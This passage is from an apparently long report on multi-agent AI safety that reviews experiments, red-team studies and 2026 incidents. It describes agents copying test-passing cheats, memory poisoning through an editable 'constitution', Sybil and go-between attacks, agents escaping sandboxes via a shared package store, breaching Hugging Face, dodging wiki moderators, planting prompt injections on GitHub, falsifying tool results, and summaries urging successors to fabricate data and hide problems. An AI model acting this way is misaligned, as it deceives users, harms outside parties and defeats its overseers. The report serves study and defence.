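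Across all tasks, correct solutions generally diluted the cheats as work passed from agent to agent. On hard tasks, cheating often persisted after the original cheater had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating increased, and the comments justifying it became more common and more persuasive. Vaid's tasks are an extreme case, because no correct program could pass all the visible tests and earn the accepted label.

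Hu and colleagues found a different ranking of models from Vaid's. After seeing ten examples from one cheating model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5 failed tasks at first and could try again with the test results in view, it cheated in about a quarter of them. In 18.6% of submissions, Opus 4.7 copied a cheat that ended the test early. It copied one that looked like ordinary test configuration much more often, so a cheat that is harder to notice can also spread better.

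A record of passed tests can also mislead an agent that doesn't copy the cheat. When Hu and colleagues asked models to assign each task to one of four agents, several models chose the cheating agent more often than they chose an honest version of it. The models had seen its past submissions and test results, and took the passed tests as a sign of skill. When a cheating agent is assigned more work, its teammates also have more cheats to read.

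### Ideas that ask to be passed on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of spread and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. Some of their examples were harmless, such as a passion for whales, while others involved promoting AI supremacy or asking agents to delete files. The researchers used a language model to rewrite each message over several generations and kept the versions that spread best.

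In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them tried to win the others over to an idea by direct message. The others could then pass the idea on through messages and files. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more widely. When the first agent could reach only one other, which had to pass the idea to the rest, few agents adopted it.

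In the other setting, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so a message could survive only in their files. An agent that had saved the message in the file containing its standing instructions, which it saw each time it started, infected its next partner 55% of the time. The rate was 17% for agents that had saved the message in another file, mostly because they did not try to spread it when they started again.

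Adding one paragraph about mind viruses to an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers had tried to adapt to the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded their infected partners to remove the message. Agents with work to do spread the ideas less, often because the work distracted them. On a simulated social network, the same search method failed to produce a successful message, partly because other posts diluted it. The researchers also found no clear success on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

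The researchers optimised their messages mainly for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and they expect a more thorough search could find stronger ones. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports less encouraging results on limiting spread through memory. In its experiments, agents wrote misaligned goals into memory, and later agents adopted them. An AI auditor reduced the rate from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory altogether left it at 11%, because the goals could still pass through ordinary files.

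### Why cheating spread more easily

The two sets of experiments differ first in what an agent has to do to spread the behavior. An infected agent has to adopt a foreign goal, remember it and decide to tell another agent. A cheating agent only has to submit its work, because the shared file automatically shows that work to its teammates. Persuasion contributed little to the spread of cheating in Vaid's teams. When the cheater endorsed its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it stayed silent.

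An agent busy with a coding job tends to forget a message about whales or AI supremacy, because it is a distraction. The agent has more reason to use the cheat, which helps with the job and was the only way to pass in Vaid's experiments.

Papadopoulos and colleagues put their warning in the agent's standing instructions before anyone had contacted it, whereas in Vaid's study a teammate gave the warning after the cheat was already in the record. After such a warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the recorded cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was marked "accepted". Repeating the warning reduced cheating further. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid's agents had a standing rule against cheating, but it included no warning that a teammate might break the rule and win approval. Such a warning might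 have protected them much better.

Differences between models are probably only part of the explanation. Both studies tested GPT-5.4. It resisted the AI supremacy message in the coding project, but it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages asking for a specific action. It also became more likely to cheat when a cheat had been accepted.

### What the instructions contributed

In all these experiments, people had set up the conflict or the temptation. Anthropic's three agents had incompatible orders and enough control over the server to lock one another out. But the set-up that Anthropic describes included no instruction to use disguises, and the runs ended very differently depending on the model, so the models' own tendencies also shaped how they handled the conflict.

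Instructions had a more direct effect in the common-pool game, where Grok 4 kept nothing without permission to manipulate and almost everything with it. Few owners would give an agent that permission in writing. Vaid's result is more worrying in practice, because the sentence that set off the first cheats only described how the system labelled submissions. A company could easily include a similar sentence in its instructions without expecting it to conflict with a rule against cheating.

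The evidence on whether better instructions can prevent such behaviour is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that warnings against collusion or unfairness were often not enough when the behaviour still benefited the agents. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents playing games together became more antisocial, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse. The warnings that worked best were more specific. The paragraph warning about mind viruses described self-spreading messages, and the honest agents in Vaid's teams named both the faulty test and the rule against exploiting it.

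## Red-team studies of agents on live platforms

The agents in Vaid's teams had a coding problem, a chat and a file of their teammates' work. Agents in real use may also have an email account, their own computer and weeks of stored notes, and strangers can often write to them. Several groups have run such agents for weeks and either attacked or observed them. These studies can uncover failures that nobody thought to test for, but they usually have no matched group of agents that were not attacked, so they seldom establish what caused a failure or how common it is.

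### Two weeks on a chat server

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study of six agents in February 2026. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others trying to break them. Each agent had an owner, an email account and a virtual computer on which it could run commands. The agents talked with people and one another on Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two, Doug and Mira, on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools such as email and chat. OpenClaw keeps an agent's memory and standing instructions in text files, which the agent can rewrite.

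This set-up let untrusted people into the agents' chat channels, against OpenClaw's security advice. People also prompted most of the agents' actions, because the agents rarely started work on their own.

### Rules in a document that an outsider could edit

A researcher who did not own the agent called Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document stayed on GitHub, a website for sharing code and text, where the researcher could keep editing it without touching Ash's files.

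The researcher then added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in a certain way. On one, it had to talk like a pirate. On another, a "security test day", it had to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When the researcher asked Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the entry, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and eventually Ash obeyed every time. It sent six manipulative emails to another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down. The researcher also added a table of banned members, and Ash removed those people from the server, including some of the researchers.

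When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained the rules without being told to. Shapira and colleagues argue that sharing the constitution with one of them, Jarvis, extended the attacker's reach to a second agent. They do not report that Jarvis acted on the rules or that Flux shut down, so the documented harm came from Ash alone.

This was memory poisoning, but the entry in Ash's memory was a link that never changed, so inspecting the memory file would not have revealed the attack. To notice it, Ash or its owner would have had to compare the current document with the version Ash had agreed to. Ash may also have trusted later versions more readily because it had helped write that one.

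### One success after many attempts

Ash refused in about half of cases, but this is not a failure rate because the cases come from one researcher repeatedly rewording instructions for one agent. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate rates, reasoning that one counterexample can prove a weakness exists, whereas proving a system is safe takes extensive evidence. They also left some unsuccessful attempts out of the paper.

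The number of attempts matters a great deal. If an attack has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it 20 times will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attackers can also keep trying, so it matters if an attack eventually succeeds. But unless a study reports the number of attempts, readers cannot tell an agent that gives in easily from one that almost never does.

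Several researchers failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded by changing their Discord display name to match the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash saw that the researcher's user ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the name as proof of identity and deleted its own memory and instruction files on request. Anyone can edit their display name, so only the user ID reliably showed who had sent a message.

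### False records that nobody planned

Some failures on the server surprised the researchers. In one case, a researcher emailed Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own mail program and announced that the secret was gone, even though the email was still in the online mailbox.

The next day, Ash posted about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A day later, the researchers learned that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". That agent probably relied on Ash's post, and if so, it recorded a deletion that never happened. Shapira and colleagues warn that an agent that misreports its own work creates a false record that people and other agents may act on. The status file in the online shop is one such record.

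Flux misread an accurate record. A researcher had asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on Discord. Flux saw its own earlier messages in the channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code for comparison. Ash realized what was happening but did not step in, and Flux took about six minutes to resolve the confusion. The messages carried Flux's own user ID, which correctly identified their author, but Flux drew the wrong conclusion from it.

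### Agents that refused or warned one another

Agents also refused several attempts to misuse shared records. A researcher asked Ash to publish a fake system announcement on Moltbook, with hidden instructions for any agent that read it to send out identifying data and spread a false alarm. Ash decoded the instructions and refused, and it also rejected versions that hid them in an image or claimed special authority. Yet it had obeyed harmful instructions in the constitution, perhaps because it regarded that document as its own rules.

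A researcher repeatedly urged Jarvis to change a bank account number in one of its owner's stored emails directly on the server, claiming that the number was wrong. Jarvis refused each time, although it was technically able to falsify the email and had earlier given the same researcher copies of the emails.

In another case, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel, Doug recognised the request and warned Mira that it looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira said it would refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no such rule in its memory files, so the lesson may not have lasted beyond the conversation. Ash's link to the constitution, by contrast, was in its memory file and carried over from one session to the next.

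Doug and Mira also rejected an email from a researcher who posed as their owner and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They were right to reject it, but they checked the claim by asking that same Discord account, and an impostor would have given the same answer. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both had relied on the same source.

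### A forum with more than a hundred agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a much larger internal platform. More than 100 agents, running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, each acted for a person. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents could post on a public forum, send direct messages, trade in a marketplace and pay one another in a shared currency. They also voted posts up or down, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. By the time of the tests, the agents had reputations and weeks of past conversations.

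| Attack | Path | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Relay message | One direct message, which each agent forwarded to another agent from the platform's directory | All six agents in the test group |
| Smear campaign | One agent's forum post, then comments and votes | 299 comments from 42 agents |
| False auditors | Direct messages from three accounts, all run by the attacker | "Many agents", with no count |
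| Go-between | One direct message to an agent, which then questioned another agent | One user's medical and other private details |

The smear campaign made the most use of the shared environment. The attacker got a well-regarded agent to post a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to upvote it and add comments. The votes made the post more visible, and more agents joined in. Some of them made up evidence, such as a claim that the accused agent had been "probing for access permissions". An agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

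The platform's voting system therefore promoted a false claim and penalised an agent that questioned it. The attacker never posted on the forum, so nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker. But the totals overstate how far the claim spread on its own. The agent that made the original post wrote 108 of the 299 comments, and Microsoft Research does not report how many comments came from agents that the attacker had nudged.

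The relay message spread without further intervention. Each agent that received it disclosed private data from its user's wallet, chose another agent and passed the message on. After six steps the message returned to the first agent and the cycle repeated. This continued for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits, and used over 100 language model calls at the users' expense. Microsoft Research later reported that the message had spread to more than 100 agents. That does not match the original figure of six, and may confuse the number of agents reached with the size of the platform or the number of calls.

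The later account also contrasts this result with a simulated marketplace in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. The contrast is weak evidence that a larger network makes agents more vulnerable, because the live platform used different models.

The false auditors exploited agents that tried to be careful. Each of the attacker's three accounts asked about the same invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it, so an agent that checked with them was still talking to the attacker. This is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as several parties, just as one robot can pose as several. One agent replied with a list of five agents it had been messaging and a summary of each conversation. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, where it could affect later tasks. The users did not know about any of this.

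The go-between attack shows how passing a request through one agent can hide its origin. The attacker told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's set-up. The first agent wrote a friendly questionnaire in its own words, so the request that reached the second agent contained no trace of the attacker. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its user's medical schedule, disability arrangements and emergency contact.

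### Warnings that spread through the same forum

Some agents refused to treat the false auditors' agreement as proof, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Another agent began posting regular warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions included only a general line about protecting private data. A third wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used its language when refusing attacks that had succeeded before.

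Microsoft Research concludes that the manifesto spread a norm through the network, including to new agents that had not yet encountered the attacks. The repeated wording is good evidence that agents had read the manifesto or picked up its wording from others. But there was no comparison platform without the manifesto, so it is hard to know how many of these agents would have refused anyway. They could also have learned from other discussions of the attacks. Vaid's experiments did have a comparison group, and a teammate's warning greatly reduced cheating in them, which makes Microsoft Research's explanation more plausible.

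### A contact list that never existed

The AI Village produced a false entry without an attacker. In this public project, agents from several companies use a group chat, shared documents and their own computers to pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the project grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day.

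In 2025, four of the agents were organising a party in San Francisco for a story they had written. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* recounts how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the list's name. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts, while several people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk.

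The empty file contained nothing false, but its name suggested that a list had once existed. The other agents also tended to accept claims that o3 had made up and save them to memory as facts. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a review by the project's organisers, puts the loss at more than eight hours and attributes it to sycophantic agreement between the agents.

Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode, in which agents searched for an imaginary document and took the human correction for gaslighting. The agents treated the logs of their own searches as evidence that the document existed. One agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the group had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". An agent that believed this history would have a reason to reject the next correction too.

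False claims also grew as agents reused them. During a project on global poverty, the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. One of them, Heifer International, sent a polite and probably automatic refusal. The agents recorded it as an endorsement to mention in all future emails. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's staff used the tool to check more than 100 million people.

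It is unclear whether Sonnet 3.7 was being deceptive when it invented figures on how many people used the agents' work. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* quotes its reasoning at the time, which mentioned only metrics "to demonstrate relevance". That explains what the figures were for, but to apply Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, we would also need to know whether the agent believed them. GPT-5 made up endorsements too, while all seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were truthful.

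Nobody can rerun those weeks to see whether the list would appear again, and the models have since changed. According to AI Digest, GPT-5.2 has not shown o3's tendency to invent resources.

### Secret saboteurs in one codebase

The Village's organisers later set up a game of deliberate manipulation. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes how twelve agents built a computer game in a shared codebase. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day. It had to slip a reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. The agents could hold up to four meetings a day to vote out a suspect.

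Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded as saboteur on its second try, after learning from earlier failures. The other agents had written programs that scanned new code for words related to eggs, and Opus got past them with a reference that used none of those words. The group caught four other saboteurs, some of which gave themselves away. Chance decided which agents played the saboteur and how often, so these results cannot be used to rank the models.

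During the search for saboteurs, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have found the word "egg" encoded in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code. There was no such message, and GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but the other agents voted unanimously to remove it for the day.

On another occasion, the agents had accurate evidence but had come to doubt it by the end of the day. Kozobarich reports that Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having done so. Opus 4.6 produced logs showing when the message was sent, but Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat. Some agents could not find the message, and the one that had first noticed it apologised for "amplifying unverified information".

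## Investigations of the 2026 incidents

In 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents they were training or testing had used shared systems in ways nobody had planned. Unlike the organisers of the AI Village, who could watch their agents at work, the investigators had to reconstruct events from logs and messages. Such investigations show what agents did when nobody had set out to study their influence on one another, but they cover only the cases that somebody noticed.

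The largest case began in a store of software packages. OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, closed-off computers meant to separate each agent from the others and, in many cases, from the internet. The agents still need software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal store that ran on a product called Artifactory. The store was an environment that the agents shared, and many of them used the same login.

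### A stray file, a note and a message board

OpenAI traced the store's history in a technical report published in August 2026. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it could not access. It tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and left a file there by accident. The report's table of events also lists an earlier file, from 20 April. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

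The next day, other agents exploring the store found similar notes and began to add their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared login allowed agents to write notes without breaking in. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to help them reach the internet. A month later, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the store.

OpenAI had several chances to step in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the store as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it went out of service. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had taken administrator-level control.

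They shut the store down, revoked the agents' credentials and brought an empty replacement online on 6 July. They also removed the shared login from new work and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance.

The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents built a new board. They could no longer leave notes in the old way, so they created folders in the store and used the folder names as messages. The clean-up had erased the old messages, but many agents still faced impossible tasks and could write to a shared store. The agents that found the new method also ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was active.

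### More than a thousand agents

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), focuses on the week from 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw.

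About 1,200 of these agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 10 July, an agent found valid logins for Hugging Face in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and another agent reproduced the method and shared it. The proportion of the board's active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the time Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, the agents had taken control of some of its servers and copied private code and data.

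Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems, and said so publicly the next day. Its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

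### How traces drew agents off their tasks

The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified flaw cannot be used to break into the program. An agent stuck on such a task often searched the package store for another way in. There it could see which packages other agents were fetching, a trace those agents had left unintentionally. If it kept looking, it found the messages.

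The agent that started the main board spent seven hours experimenting with folders in the store, concluded that its task was impossible, and then posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages between them. Wijk and colleagues point out that any agent with permission to install packages could also post, and that the store was not designed to isolate its users from one another.

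OpenAI's figures also link the board to tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work longer.

An agent new to the board found requests, job assignments and large joint projects, most of which aimed to make an automated grader accept answers obtained by cheating. One long-running agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent, sometimes through several intermediaries.

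Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." As in Vaid's experiments, agents seem to have taken others' rule-breaking as permission. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

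Discussion on the board occasionally led agents to hold back. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but asked the others first. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped the idea.

### Pressure to sacrifice a run

Some of the joint projects needed experiments that could make an agent fail its own task. For example, an agent might shut down the program it was supposed to break into, to see what the system would replace it with. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little working time left and persuade them to volunteer.

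The recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. Its recruiter replied that the agent's own score was already lost, that the result would save hundreds of others, and "please honor commit". The agent appears to have gone ahead. Another agent still had plenty of working time and worried about wasting its chance, but it agreed to sacrifice its final attempt after others urged it to. A third tried a risky experiment at another agent's request and never reported back. The other agents concluded that its run was over and warned against repeating the test.

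The claim that an agent's score was already lost was based on a mistake. Agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a grader would examine their full records and reject any agent that had seen the answer illegitimately. OpenAI was not running this check, so some of the agents that gave up their runs could still have passed. The board's founder included the mistaken belief in its notes to its successor, and agents based their plans on it for days.

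No agent is known to have spread this belief to deceive others. Like the contact list that the AI Village's agents searched for, it passed from writers who believed it to readers who could not test it. It still led some agents to act against their own interests, which is also what the recruiters wanted agents to do.

### Conflicts and altered copies

Wijk and colleagues document mostly cooperation through a shared environment, with some pressure and conflict. They report no plot by agents to deceive their peers. The agents shared discoveries freely, often with no benefit to their own tasks. Those harmed were OpenAI, which had meant the agents to work separately, and Hugging Face.

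The conflicts were mainly over shared files. Agents posted "HOLD" to reserve something and "VETO" to stop another agent's plan. These conventions often worked. In one case, an agent noticed that a colleague responsible for a shared file had gone silent, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only after it ended without objections. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before carrying out a risky step. A third found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold, and suspected either carelessness or malice.

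Names were unreliable too, since anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages.

When agents did try to deceive, their targets were usually outside the group. For example, one submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and described it as temporary diagnostics. Another case involved possible secrecy towards peers. An agent considered keeping a method off the board until it had finished using it, partly because a rush of other agents might get the flaw fixed.

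The agents came closest to poisoning the store itself when they altered copies of the programs they were supposed to break into, so that the store would deliver these easier versions in place of the originals. Wijk and colleagues found that agents got altered copies into the store's cache but never saw the store deliver one. OpenAI describes a case that began on 9 July, in which agents got the store to file an altered program under a trusted name. Another test asking for the trusted program could then have received and automatically run the altered one, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

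The agents behind that attempt were trying to make their own task solvable, but the cache would have served the altered program to anyone who requested it by name. An agent that writes to a shared resource can therefore endanger others who read from it, even if it has no interest in them.

On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found code and secret keys that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator rights.

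### How far the records can be trusted

OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen because they contained signs of the break-in, but these held only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced them, so the final collection covers the board well.

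This evidence reveals little about agents that never found the board. There was also no comparison group of agents with the same tasks but no messages to read, so nobody can tell how many of the 700 would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. The rise from 20% to over 90% after one agent shared a working method suggests that the board mattered a great deal, but most of the agents on it were already looking for a way to cheat.

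Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They checked samples of its work by hand and found errors, and they could not rule out that it had lied. They also warn that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so it may have made their reasoning or teamwork look better than it was.

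The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence: as a test, they had falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided free use of its models and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to allow such investigations affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report, but they stand by their conclusions.

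The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do. In preliminary trials after the incident, OpenAI repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. The agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.

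### A rare accident or a wider tendency

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a long time, and messages that led other models away from their goals. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes the company calling the incident a "warning shot" and listing "agents adopting goals from one another" among the contributing patterns.

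Wijk and colleagues do not say whether the incident was rare, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of a broader pattern. They emphasise what the agents achieved together, and think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the same milestones alone, partly because the group could use information from members that had sacrificed their runs.

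In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) classes the case as unsanctioned coordination and argues that the group made the agents' individual failings worse. Anderson also warns that many agents may fail at once through "environment-agent spread". If a feature of a company's code repository or a popular website misleads one agent, it may mislead every similar agent that reads it.

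Anderson adds that the strength of this effect is unclear, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already misbehaving. Anderson also writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. According to OpenAI's report, however, some staff had seen the board, but the people in charge of the response did not understand what it was.

The July attack may well have been exceptional in scale, but the conditions that contributed to it were not unusual. More than a fifth of the ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any model, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and agents had been leaving one another notes since May. When OpenAI reviewed a training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level while more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour developed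 from training in which agents worked together through an official channel.

### A message board on someone else's website

During the same spring, OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki as a message board. DseWiki is a German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, and it had been dormant for some time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) summarises a group of independent researchers' findings in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned them up on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They seem to have been working against a time limit and leaving one another answers.

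On 19 June, the agents noticed that someone was deleting their pages in alphabetical order. They made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ" so the deletions would reach them last, and one agent posted a notice telling others where to look. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in July.

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports a total of 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names. Some messages discussed how to impersonate the site's moderators, which would have misled the wiki's human users as well as other agents. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* reports that OpenAI said the case was unrelated to Hugging Face.

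The wiki was a commons, so a volunteer moderator with no control over the agents had to clean it up. OpenAI could shut down its own store, but the moderator could only delete pages while the agents made new ones. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Much of that activity remains unconfirmed, and by September OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

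### False identities and planted instructions on GitHub

AISI's case includes clearer attempts to mislead. The institute was giving AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, and they had open internet access so they could download tools. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

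AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) included at least one such action. These percentages are not good estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

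That agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

This is much closer to subtle manipulation than the messages on OpenAI's board. Proposing a change, commenting on it and correcting an earlier post are all ordinary uses of GitHub, but here they misrepresented who supported the code and what it did. The fake identities were a Sybil attack, like the false auditors on Microsoft's platform. The posts were meant for a person, and everyone who later installed the project would have depended on that person's decision.

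The agent also planted prompt injections where it expected people's coding assistants to read them, and it sent people files and messages meant to get them or their assistants to run harmful code. AISI reports that the most serious attempts failed and that it found no resulting real-world harm. It adds that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

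Traces also passed between separate test runs. One agent left public notes on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. As with OpenAI's board, the notes were meant to help their readers and apparently did. The reuse also means the runs were not fully independent, which is another reason to be wary of the percentages.

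AISI had asked for the models' usual filters against hacking to be switched off, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions affected real people, and said its early analysis gave a mixed picture. AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the open-source project.

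### Instructions inherited by a later context

The smallest shared environment in these incidents was a summary with one writer and one reader. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the agent writes a summary and continues in a fresh context that contains the summary instead of the full history. The agent then has to rely on the summary, just as the shop's releaser relied on the status file.

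In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some models in training had added unauthorised instructions to these summaries. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes two sets of cases. In the first, monitoring of one unreleased model found 27 summaries with instructions resembling a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model ignore its rules. One contained a fake security alert with an instruction to disregard the developer's messages. In its next context, the model recognised the alert as suspicious and continued the task.

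A less dramatic instruction worked during a literature review, when a summary included a new rule that the final answer must be under 30 words, with no tools and no citations. The agent followed the rule in its next context, gave a 23-word refusal and received a failing grade. The rule may have worked where the false alarm failed because it looked like an ordinary formatting requirement, but one example of each is not enough to tell.

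The instructions in these summaries were also hard to reproduce, and never reappeared when OpenAI had the model write the full summaries again. OpenAI suspects that the model had trouble ending its summaries, so the text may have been an accident, though it still misled the reader.

In the second set, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries that encouraged later contexts to hide problems. One agent building a financial model could not find the historical figures it needed. In its summary, it proposed making up plausible values and disclosing this only if the user asked. Another told its successor not to mention that the versions of some sources did not match their labels. Later contexts often followed such instructions.

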